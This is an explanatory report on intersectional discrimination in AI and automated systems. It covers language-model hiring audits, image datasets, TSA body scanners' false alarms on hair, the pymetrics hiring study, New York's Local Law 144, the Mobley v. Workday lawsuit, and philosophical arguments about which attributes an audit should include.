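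The share of candidates the models accepted may explain part of this. In the simple task, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, which leaves little room for groups to differ. Mistral Small accepted 87% in that task but 40% with the realistic details. The same underlying bias can produce a different gap when the cut-off moves, as with the pass marks in the earlier example of two biased scores.

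Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted a résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé under "Todd Baker". It treated the military career on the résumé as a sign of discipline for Williams, but partly as a lack of experience at modern technology companies for Baker. The two candidates differ in both race and gender, so the example doesn't show whether race, gender or the combination changed the decision.

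Like a name, a person's college can act as a proxy for race, although it is not a protected attribute. The researchers removed the names and added a line about an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university nearby (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the graduates of the Black colleges. Morehouse can signal gender as well as race because it is a men's college.

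To reduce bias, Karvonen and Marks altered the models' internal activations. They found one direction that separates Black from white candidates and another that separates men from women, then moved every candidate's representation to the midpoint along both. The racial and gender gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting they tested. But the method treats race and gender as separate directions, and the researchers also measured the two gaps separately. If a model also represents Black women in a way that neither direction captures, the correction could miss it. They list intersectional bias as a topic for future work.

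### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the largest comparison across models. They gave fourteen models profiles for about 6,000 real job postings and asked whether to call the applicant back, yes or no. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. For thirteen of the models, they also compared men's and women's names. These are five of the results:

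| Model (release) | White minus Black callback rate | Men minus women | Pairs where the name's race changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) | +2.1 points | +1.9 points | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | −0.4 (not significant) | −5.8 | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | −3.0 | −0.8 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | −0.1 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | 7.4% |
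| GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | −1.6 | −0.7 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white names and the only one that significantly favoured men's names. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap by race. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the only model from the earlier generation in the comparison.

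The last column shows why a gap near zero can mislead. GPT-5.4-mini has no significant gap by race or gender, yet in 1,775 pairs of otherwise identical applicants it accepted only one of the two, choosing the applicant with the white name in 871 pairs and the one with the Black name in 904. These differences may be arbitrary, or they may follow a pattern that cancels out in the averages, such as a penalty for Black men and an advantage for Black women. Gao and colleagues created profiles for all four combinations of race and gender but published only the separate gaps by race and by gender, which can't distinguish between these possibilities.

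*Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses first names for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women, with 40 names for each of the eight combinations of race and gender. Using many names makes it less likely that the associations of one unusual name will be mistaken for an effect of race.

### Why the results point in different directions

The age of the model can't explain all the disagreement, because results also conflict for the same model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women about 0.45 points more than men in the scoring experiment by An and colleagues, but favoured men in Gao and colleagues' callback experiment. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a similar conflict over one version of ChatGPT 3.5. One résumé study found extensive bias by gender and race, while another found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

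A common explanation for the advantage of women and Black candidates is post-training, in which developers train a model further, often with human feedback, after it has learned from a large body of text. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and they suspect that attempts to correct bias during post-training are the reason. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models give this explanation weak support. They descend from a model trained only to predict the next word, and they mostly favoured white names, but that result reversed when the names were equally common.

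Post-training also doesn't obviously explain why a model would raise Black women's scores and lower Black men's. An and colleagues suggest in the VoxDev article that developers may have overcorrected some biases while introducing others. That would produce the pattern if, for example, the corrections addressed bias against women and against Black people in general but left a stereotype of Black men in place. None of these studies tested this directly by comparing the same model before and after post-training.

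A gap between the scores for two names doesn't show whether the model raised one applicant's score or lowered the other's. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore included résumés with no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either. A ChatGPT model raised the underqualified applicant's score only when the name was typically Black. An audit that compared only men with women would have missed the first two effects.

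An employer therefore learns little from a published average for "language models". To find out how its own software treats Black men, the employer would have to test the model version, prompt, job descriptions and cut-off that it uses, and report results for the four groups separately.

### Stereotypes that belong to a combination

A model that penalizes only Black men may also associate combined groups with traits that it doesn't associate with either broader group. The psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau argued in 2013 that people do this. An emergent stereotype is a trait that people link to, for example, Black women but not to Black people or women in general. It is the equivalent in language of an interaction in selection rates, because adding the stereotypes of the two broader groups together wouldn't predict it.

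In 2021, Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan searched word embeddings for traits associated only with a combination of protected attributes. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers can measure how close a trait word is to names typical of Black women, then compare that with its closeness to names typical of other groups. If the word is close to Black women's names but not to those of Black men or white women, it may reflect an emergent stereotype.

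Wilson and Caliskan used their résumé results to test three of Ghavami and Peplau's hypotheses:

- The bias against a combined group is more than the sum of the biases by race and by gender.
- Bias by race resembles the bias between Black and white men more than that between Black and white women.
- Bias by gender resembles the bias between white men and white women more than that between Black men and Black women.

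They concluded that their results supported all three. The gender gap was more one-sided among Black names (18 tests to 4) than among white names (7 to 5), which points to an interaction. However, a count of significant tests doesn't measure the size of an effect, so it can't show that the combined bias differs from the sum of the separate biases. The support for the third hypothesis is also odd, because the audit by gender alone favoured men, whereas both comparisons within a race leaned towards women, though the white one leaned less.

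*Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* examined CLIP, a model that links pictures with text and forms part of the image generator Stable Diffusion. CLIP associated men with science and women with the arts, with an effect size of 0.63, which rose to 1.48 when the comparison was between white men and Black women. The paper concludes that skin colour amplifies the gender bias. But white men and Black women differ in both skin colour and gender, so a separate association between white people and science could explain the increase. Showing amplification would also require the figures for white women and Black men.

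### Questions about stereotypes

Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. In one question, a Black man and a white woman approach the narrator, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. The story gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the man was lost and the woman wanted to buy cannabis.

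Without the clue, five of the six models chose "unknown" at least 99% of the time on questions about race and gender, and 82% to 91% of the time on questions about race and social class (which the stories signal through occupations). Llama-3-8B chose it only 24% and 46% of the time, respectively. With the clue, stereotypes affected some of the models' answers about race and class. All six models were more accurate when the right answer matched a stereotype (72% to 80%) than when it contradicted one (58% to 67%).

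For race and gender, Boufaied and colleagues report the opposite for five of the six models, but this finding is unreliable. For every model, the published table lists the same figure for a separate bias score and for accuracy on questions that contradict a stereotype, which suggests a copying error. If the figures are correct, Llama's results imply that fewer than 6% of the questions contradicted a stereotype, because its overall accuracy is the same as its accuracy on the remaining questions. The reversal would then be based on fewer than 160 of the 2,616 questions.

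They also applied subgroup fairness and differential fairness to the answers. The largest weighted gap was never above 0.03, but weighting by subgroup size can hide large gaps in small subgroups. The questions use 15 labels for race or ethnicity, so with two genders there can be 30 subgroups. A subgroup with a thirtieth of the cases could get the favourable answer 60 percentage points less often than average and still have a weighted gap of only 0.02. Himmelreich and colleagues object to this weakness. By contrast, the differential fairness parameter was infinite for five models on race and gender questions with a clue, because some subgroup never got the favourable answer. Both measures also depend on the answer key, since a model that answers every question correctly will reproduce any imbalance in it.

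The set-up can't isolate an interaction either. The researchers kept only questions in which the two people differ in both traits, such as a Black man and a white woman. If a model wrongly accuses the man, the cause may be his race, his gender or the combination. Questions in which the two people share one trait would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers discarded them.

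Boufaied and colleagues also asked each model 448 of the questions 20 times each to check whether its answers stayed the same. On average, Gemma-3 gave its most common answer in 99.7% of the repeats and Llama-3 in 73%. On the 112 questions that implied wrongdoing and gave no clue to the answer, Llama-3 gave the stereotyped answer at least once to every question, and Claude Sonnet 4 never gave it. An audit that asks each question only once could therefore be misleading if the model's answers vary.

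### Hair, tattoos and headscarves in photographs

A name can signal race and gender but not what someone looks like, so researchers need labelled pictures to test software on traits such as hair. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) created *FACET*, a set of 32,000 photographs showing 50,000 people in 52 roles, such as guitarist, doctor or hairdresser. Trained reviewers labelled 13 attributes of each person and picture, including apparent age and gender, hair colour, hair type, facial hair, tattoos, headscarves, hats and eyewear.

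Gustafson and colleagues labelled skin tone in FACET on the ten-tone Monk scale. They preferred it to the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict sunburn and which distinguishes poorly between darker tones. Three reviewers each chose at least two neighbouring tones per person, and FACET keeps the full spread of their choices. The reviewers also recorded the lighting, because shadows change how dark skin appears. FACET includes labels for hair type partly because image software relies heavily on texture.

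With these labels, an auditor can check whether software fails to detect darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people, and whether that gap is larger for people with coily hair than for those with straight hair. The second check tests for an interaction between skin tone, which stands in for race, and hair texture, which most discrimination laws don't list. Gustafson and colleagues found that current models' performance differed across single attributes and across combinations, including hair colour with skin tone.

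Even 50,000 people make small groups when an auditor divides them into combinations. There are about 960 people per role on average, and splitting them by two genders, three bands of skin tone and four types of hair would leave about 40 per combination, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In ordinary photographs, other things also vary along with the trait being tested. If people with coily hair more often appear in poor light, software may overlook them because of the light rather than their hair.

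*SocialCounterfactuals* (2024) uses Stable Diffusion to generate sets of images with a crossed design. Within each set, the scene and occupation stay the same while two traits vary, such as race and gender, or race and a physical trait like tattoos or body size. But the image generator has learned stereotypes too. If it changes a person's expression or clothes when it adds tattoos, the tested model may react to those changes.

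A German investigation had found that glasses and head coverings changed how AI rated job applicants on video. In *I Tested AI on Different Black Hairstyles. The Results Surprised Me*, the organisational psychologist Janice Gassam Asare (2025) ran a small test to see whether hairstyle would do the same. She used ChatGPT's image generator to make four pictures of a Black woman, with long straight hair, a large afro, a short afro and braids, and four of a white woman, with long hair, curls, a bob and a pixie cut.

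She gave the pictures to Clarifai, which attaches descriptive words to images, to Amazon Rekognition, which analyses and compares faces, and to the chatbot Claude, which she asked who looked most professional and most intelligent. Straight hair got the Black woman the highest ratings for professionalism from all three systems. They disagreed about the other styles:

- Braids were the only one of the Black woman's hairstyles that got no words related to intelligence from the image-analysis tools, and they also brought lower ratings for happiness than straight hair or the large afro. Claude rated the braids positively.
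- The large afro got more neutral or positive words than the braids, which Asare had not expected.
- Claude gave its highest rating for intelligence to the short afro.

Claude used words related to intelligence to describe the white woman with every hairstyle, though it rated her curls as less professional than the bob and the pixie cut. Human recruiters in the earlier experiments also rated white women as somewhat less professional when they had curly hair.

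The test is a pilot, with one picture per hairstyle and no repeated runs. No picture showed the white woman in braids, so the test can't separate a penalty for braids from a penalty for braids on Black women. Claude also compared each woman only with herself. The prompts differed in more than race, because Asare told Claude that the white woman was her friend Karen.

Rekognition gave a similarity score of 0% to generated images of the Black woman with a large afro and with a short afro. Asare warns that such a failure could lock Black women out of phones or buildings when they change their hair. But images of the white woman with long hair and with a bob also scored 0%, and the image generator may have drawn a slightly different face each time. Photographs of one real woman in several wigs would show whether the hair was responsible.

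## Evidence from systems in use and from mandatory audits

Experimenters can test software on pictures of any hairstyle they choose, but researchers studying a system in daily use depend on what its operator chose to record, which rarely includes hair. Airport security illustrates this problem well because its machines physically react to hair.

### Hair in the body scanner

The full-body scanners at US airports use millimetre waves to find objects under clothing, including non-metallic ones. Software marks anything unusual on a generic outline of a body, and a Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officer pats down the traveller at that spot.

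In 2019 ProPublica reported that airport body scanners were prone to false alarms for Afros, braids and twists. A TSA officer in Texas said the machine alarms more for Black women because their hair is thicker and often in braids or dreadlocks. The TSA had already asked manufacturers in 2018 how to improve the screening of hair and headwear in compliance with Title VI, the statute on race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Its website warned that braids, buns, ponytails, wigs and extensions could set off an alarm.

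The scanner has no information about race, but it burdens Black women because it alarms more often for thick or braided hair, which they have more often than other passengers. Employer B in the earlier example, which rejected everyone with braids, follows the same pattern. One white traveller told ProPublica that officers searched her short, voluminous hair when she left it curly but never when she had straightened it, which suggests that the machine reacts to the hair regardless of who wears it.

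Officers may also search a passenger's hair without an alarm if it looks as though it could hide something, and race could directly affect that decision. Jazzmen Knoderer said officers searched her on three trips in a row, once when she wore twists and twice when she wore an Afro, and that she had not gone through a scanner first. If officers search full hair on Black women but ignore equally full hair on white women, that is an interaction, as at Employer A. The TSA said it had found no evidence of discrimination, and a senior official said that she, a white woman, got a hair pat-down every time she travelled.

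None of these accounts gives a rate. ProPublica received 720 responses when it asked about hair searches, 311 from people who identified only as Black and 313 from people who identified only as white, but these people chose to respond. The TSA received 73 complaints of racially discriminatory hair searches in 2017 and 105 in 2018. Press coverage may explain the rise, and most of ProPublica's respondents hadn't known they could complain.

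Laboratory tests are better evidence about the machine itself, because they leave out the officers' choices. *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that false alarms were more frequent when test passengers wore turbans or wigs, and more frequent for overweight people than for people of normal weight. The public version omits the rates and does not mention braids. The laboratory could test braids in the same way, by scanning the same people with and without them, and would not need to know anyone's race.

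### The male and female buttons

Until 2023, an officer had to enter each passenger's sex into the scanner by pressing a pink or a blue button. Officers usually decided within seconds, from appearance. The software then compared the passenger's body with the expected body for that sex.

In a second investigation in 2019, ProPublica spoke to several women whose breasts had set off the alarm because an officer had scanned them as men. The women believed that their short hair or, in one case, baggy clothes had misled the officer. Short hair did not cause this problem for men, and officers were likely to press the right button for a woman with long hair. The false alarms came from an interaction between a protected attribute, being a woman, and an unprotected one, having short hair, through an officer's hurried guess. These few accounts can show how such false alarms happen, but not how common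 they are.

For transgender passengers, either button could lead to an alarm. Between January 2016 and April 2019, 298 complaints concerned transgender passengers. That was 5% of all civil rights complaints to the TSA, although transgender people make up slightly less than 1% of the population. Even that figure may be too low, because only 14 of the 174 transgender and gender nonconforming people who described their experiences to ProPublica had filed a complaint.

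The TSA finished installing new scanner software at about 340 airports in June 2023, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a review first published in 2022 and later updated. The new software works without the buttons officers used to select a passenger's sex, so their guesses can no longer cause this kind of alarm.

### What the TSA records

The agency also reported that pat-downs fell from about 52% of passengers in fiscal year 2022 to about 27% with the new software at some 20 selected airports. The two figures may not cover the same mix of airports. More importantly, the overall rate can fall while the gap between groups widens. Suppose that passengers with braids make up 5% of the total, and that their pat-down rate falls from 70% to 60% while everyone else's falls from 51% to 25%. The overall rate then drops from 52% to 27%, but passengers with braids go from being searched 1.4 times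 as often as others to 2.4 times as often.

To find out whether something like this happened, an auditor would need to know how many Black women with and without braids went through the scanner, and how many in each group set it off. The TSA required its scanners to log the number of people scanned, the number of alarms and where on the body each alarm occurred, but in 2014 GAO found that TSA headquarters did not collect these figures. Even a complete log would show only how often people's heads set off alarms, without recording their race, gender or hairstyle.

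In 2022 the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) still had no data on which passengers it referred for extra screening. The TSA has since introduced a form that records the cause and length of such screening and details such as head coverings or wheelchairs. GAO's description of the form does not mention race or hairstyle. As of October 2023 the TSA planned to study the causes of false alarms and compare them with complaints. *H.R. 8641* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, would require GAO to assess every year whether screening complies with the TSA's non-discrimination policies.

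### Hiring software, position by position

Hiring records are better, since some employers ask applicants for their race and gender. The largest study of such records, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applications went through software from one company, pymetrics.

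Applicants play pymetrics's online games, which measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5, on average 58% of all applicants, and recruiters are unlikely to look at the files of the rest. The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics says that it tries to remove bias from each model before use.

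When the researchers pooled all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each job position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests:

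| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Recommendations lost, compared with the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The position applied for is an unprotected attribute, and an audit by position alone would show only that some jobs are harder to get than others. The disparity appears when the auditor combines position with race. Grouping the positions by type of occupation was not enough to reveal the disparity. Among the named occupation groups, only architecture and engineering had average ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and the data included few positions of this type.

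The main mechanism here seems to be dilution, as in the headscarf example, rather than cancellation, as in the braids example, where a gain for some Black applicants offset a loss for others. Only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so they could do little to balance the 82 with adverse impact against Black applicants. Most positions had smaller gaps. If the software had recommended Black applicants at the top group's rate in those 82 positions and changed nothing else, their overall rate would have risen from 52.5% to about 60%, above the white rate.

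The true number of affected positions may be higher, because only 40% of applicants reported their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 did. The study has no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it can't show whether the models picked good employees or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Those questions matter in a lawsuit, where proving adverse impact is only the first step. The study also doesn't establish what caused the adverse impact. A model trained on current employees could learn traits that are common in one racial group among them, but the researchers did not test this.

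### Race and gender in the same data

An appendix to the study crosses race with gender. It gives the following recommendation rates, from which one can calculate impact ratios against the highest group, white men:

| | Recommended | Impact ratio | Applications to positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.9% |
| White women | 58.2% | 1.00 | 0.7% |
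| Hispanic men | 56.8% | 0.97 | 4.3% |
| Hispanic women | 56.7% | 0.97 | 2.7% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 0.93 | 19.5% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 0.91 | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 0.89 | 35.4% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 0.89 | 19.6% |

The figure was higher for both Black women (43.8%) and Black men (35.4%) than for all Black applicants (25.9%). A penalty specific to Black women could not raise the figure for Black men. The likelier reason is that the audit by race and gender compares each group with a more demanding standard, so the 43.8% is weaker evidence of intersectional discrimination than it may appear. Suppose 60% of white men, 50% of white women and 45% of Black applicants of either sex are recommended for a position, and the four groups are equally large. By race alone, the ratio is 45 to 55, or 0.82, which passes. By race and gender, it is 45 to 60, or 0.75, so both Black groups fail.

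The pooled rates suggest small interactions between race and gender. Asian women's rate is 2.1 percentage points lower than the separate effects of race and gender predict, and Black women's is 1.1 points higher. With this many applications, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. However, men and women of different races may have applied for different jobs, which could produce such differences even if the effects of race and gender were additive in every model. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the racial disparities look much the same for both genders. Race with position was the combination that mattered most in these records.

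### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to produce a table like the one above. Since July 2023, it has barred employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The city's rules require impact ratios for each of two sexes, each of seven racial or ethnic categories, and each of the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.

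An audit under these rules would have detected the discrimination in the gerrymandering example from Kearns and colleagues, but it would have missed most of the problem at pymetrics, because every ratio in the table is at least 0.89. The city lets a vendor's auditor use data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all of that data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately instead.

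The rules also let the auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must explain why and still give the category's number of applicants and selection rate. A percentage is a poor way to identify groups too small to produce reliable ratios. Black women submitted about 68,000 of the applications to pymetrics clients, enough for a precise estimate. Their applications are roughly 4% of those from people of known race and gender but only 1.6% of all applications, so an auditor who calculated the percentage from all applications could leave them out. At a firm with 300 applicants, a category with 3% of them must be included, even though it contains only nine people and a single decision changes its selection rate by 11 percentage points.

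The ratios required by Local Law 144 don't cover age, disability, religion or any unprotected attribute such as hair. Software that rejected most Black applicants over 50 could therefore show no disparity in its published audit if it selected enough younger Black applicants. The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, although anyone suing under another statute could use that ratio as evidence.

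Many employers might not publish an audit. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on the resulting "null compliance", in which an outsider can't tell whether a company that has posted no audit is breaking the law or has concluded that the law does not apply.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", as reported in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), whereas the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,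 NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Complaints are a weak basis for enforcement because an applicant rejected by software may not know that software was involved, let alone that it treated a particular combination of traits differently.

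### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over hiring software involves age and disability, two of the traits that New York's audits omit. Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that its screening tools rejected him because of his race, age and disability.

Mobley sued the vendor rather than the employers that turned him down. Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer, so the discrimination statutes did not apply to it. The court let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, a law firm's summary, lists the claims by statute:

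| Statute | Traits |
|---|---|
| Title VII | Race and sex |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Disability |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Age |
| California's Fair Employment and Housing Act | Race, gender and age |

The plaintiffs thus argue the traits separately, each under the statute that protects it. This could miss discrimination against older Black applicants such as Mobley. For example, if Workday's tools advanced 60% of younger Black applicants, 40% of older Black applicants and 50% of white applicants of any age, and the four groups were equal in size, Black and white applicants would both advance at a rate of 50%. The rates would be 55% for younger applicants and 45% for older ones, a ratio of 0.82. Both comparisons would pass the four-fifths rule, even though the ratio of older to younger Black applicants' rates would be 0.67.

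No single federal statute lists both race and age. A plaintiff could try to argue under Title VII that age is a "plus" attached to race, following the sex-plus cases. California offers a more direct route because its employment statute now covers combinations of protected attributes. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law about screening at Workday's headquarters in the state to proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). Workday had argued that the law did not protect people outside California who applied for jobs outside the state. The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, so it did not decide whether the software discriminates.

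The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to join it as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject those classes and break up the age group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). A hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

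Workday's arguments show how hard a combined claim would be to prove. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. If that is right, nobody can calculate a selection rate for older Black applicants from those data. Workday also says that there is no evidence that its software scored most of the 15,000. Of the employers mentioned in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, and applicants report rejection or silence from both groups. These reports are little evidence either way, because most applications fail at any employer. Showing whether the features made a difference would require selection rates.

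Workday also argues that employers configure the features differently and make the final decisions, so a court would have to consider each job separately. The pymetrics study gives this some support, since it found that adverse impact varied by position. Pooling data across positions can hide discrimination, but if every position is a separate case, few applicants will find it worthwhile to sue, and a single position may have too few older Black applicants for a statistical test.

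### The 2025 executive order on disparate impact

Most of the evidence from these systems concerns effects rather than intent. A scanner that flags braids has no intent, and applicants rarely have proof that an employer chose its software to exclude them. Their claims therefore usually depend on disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent.

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. An executive order can't amend a statute, and private plaintiffs may still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII. Judge Lin approved the age group in *Mobley* three weeks after the order and allowed the California claims a year later. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate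 Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which represents older Americans, has supported the disparate impact theory in the case.

Plaintiffs lose the government's help. Earlier in the case, the EEOC backed Mobley when Workday moved to dismiss, citing guidance on hiring software that has since been deleted. The EEOC can also investigate an employer without waiting for an applicant to discover a pattern, which matters most when the pattern involves a combination of attributes that no published audit reports. Workday has separately challenged the age claim. According to HR Dive, it argued that the federal age statute does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held.

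The order may matter more for airport passengers than for job applicants. The TSA cited Title VI when it asked manufacturers for scanners that work better with hair, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval*, private plaintiffs can't sue under that statute over effects alone. That left federal agencies to enforce Title VI's protection against discriminatory effects, and the order tells them to stop doing so.

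## Arguments about which attributes should count

New York's hiring audits leave out age, and the airport scanners' logs leave out hair. These choices determine what discrimination an auditor can find. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed many rules for choosing attributes, and one philosopher argues that the usual approach to subgroups offers no good way to do so.

### Kong's dilemma

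Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues roughly as follows:

1. On the usual view, software is fair if every subgroup formed from the protected attributes has about the same chance of a good outcome.
2. An auditor must either include every attribute that could affect the decision or stop at some of them.
3. An auditor who includes every attribute keeps splitting groups until only individuals remain, and parity between individuals does nothing specific about racism or sexism.
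4. An auditor who stops earlier leaves some groups out, and critics can call that selection arbitrary, just as they object to auditing race and sex separately.
5. The usual view therefore either dissolves groups into individuals or repeats the gerrymandering it was supposed to cure.

Kong's example is a company whose hiring software was trained on 25 years of applications to predict who will stay at least four years and be promoted. The software favours white men over Asian women, so the company sets out to equalise hiring rates by race and gender. But the software might also distinguish between two groups of Asian men. Those with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities mostly succeeded at the company in the past, while those with US citizenship and degrees from West Coast universities mostly did not. Kong asks whether the second group needs protection, as Asian women do, or whether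 its poor record is a coincidence, a question that parity by race and gender does not settle.

Her third premise is right. Fourteen yes-or-no attributes already produce more combinations than there are people in a pool of 10,000 applicants. Once each subgroup has only one member, its selection rate is either 0% or 100%, so every employer that accepts some applicants and rejects others fails the audit.

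The fourth premise is weaker. A stopping point is not arbitrary if the auditor has a good reason for it, even though any stopping point can be criticized. US immigration law, for example, forbids most employers from preferring visa holders to citizens when hiring, so an auditor has a reason to check citizenship. The auditor has no comparable reason to check which coast an applicant studied on, unless evidence suggests that the coast is a proxy for something else. Kong does establish that the reason has to come from outside the parity requirement.

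Kong rejects group size as a reason for choosing which groups to audit, though it is a popular one. Kearns and colleagues limit their audit to groups large enough for reliable statistics, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit theirs to groups that a program can identify efficiently. Kong replies that a group may be small in the data because of the exclusion that an audit should find. A group may also be missing from the data altogether. When airport scanners offered officers only a male and a female button, the data recorded no passengers as non-binary, so nobody could count the false alarms for non-binary passengers.

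### Intersectionality as a rule of inquiry

Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, think the regress continues even past the individual, because the same woman is young and later old, employed and later unemployed. The regress could also undermine lawsuits. Suppose twelve Asian-American women sue over racialised sexual harassment. If every combination of traits produced its own kind of discrimination, the employer could answer that a middle-class Vietnamese plaintiff and a working-class Chinese plaintiff had not suffered the same wrong, so the women could not sue as a group.

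Gasdaglis and Madva avoid the regress by treating intersectionality as an instruction to inquirers instead of a general claim about the world. They borrow from Immanuel Kant's notion of a regulative principle. A zoologist who has grouped dogs, coyotes and wolves together should look for differences among them, without assuming that every group must contain some. Similarly, Gasdaglis and Madva ask researchers and activists to treat social categories "as if they are indefinitely mutually informing", with the aim of exposing and resisting injustice. The regress follows only from the claim that all categories always interact, and researchers who keep looking for interactions will sometimes find none.

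They illustrate the method with an experiment by the sociologist David Pedulla. Participants suggested a starting salary for a job applicant called either Brad Miller or Darnell Jackson, who had been president of either the Student Advisory Council or the Gay Student Advisory Council. Participants suggested lower salaries for the straight Black man and the gay white man than for the straight white man, but not for the gay Black man. Pedulla argues that a stereotype of Black men as threatening and a stereotype of gay men as feminine offset each other. Researchers who studied race alone, or who assumed that disadvantages always add up, would have missed this.

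Gasdaglis and Madva's principle solves the logical problem of the regress, and it gives an auditor some guidance. If women complain about a dress code, it prompts the auditor to ask whether the code falls harder on Black women, which could lead the auditor to consider braids. It is also a reason to reopen the list of attributes at the next audit. But an auditor with a deadline has to decide which combinations to test first and when to stop, and the principle provides no rule for either. Each further question also requires another statistical test, which can produce a false positive. And to decide whether alma mater matters in Kong's example, the auditor would already need to know whether it is connected with injustice.

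The purpose of an audit can partly settle which attributes to include. Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that infinite regress becomes serious "only in the abstract". Crenshaw needed only two races and two sexes to make her point. An auditor checking legal compliance needs the attributes in the relevant statute, and a researcher who doubts a vendor's claim of fairness needs to find only one group that fares badly. Purpose helps less when an auditor wants to certify that software is fair in general, because that claim doesn't limit which attributes to check.

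### Closed and open lists

A closed legal list covers only the grounds it names. Employers know in advance what they may not do, auditors know which data to collect, and elected legislators choose the grounds. But protection arrives late. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compares eight sources of law, from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to US lending law. All eight cover race and religion, five cover property or wealth, and three cover sexual orientation. The paper's table has no row for hair or dress. Kong objects to relying on legal lists because sexual orientation and gender identity needed protection long before most legislatures provided it.

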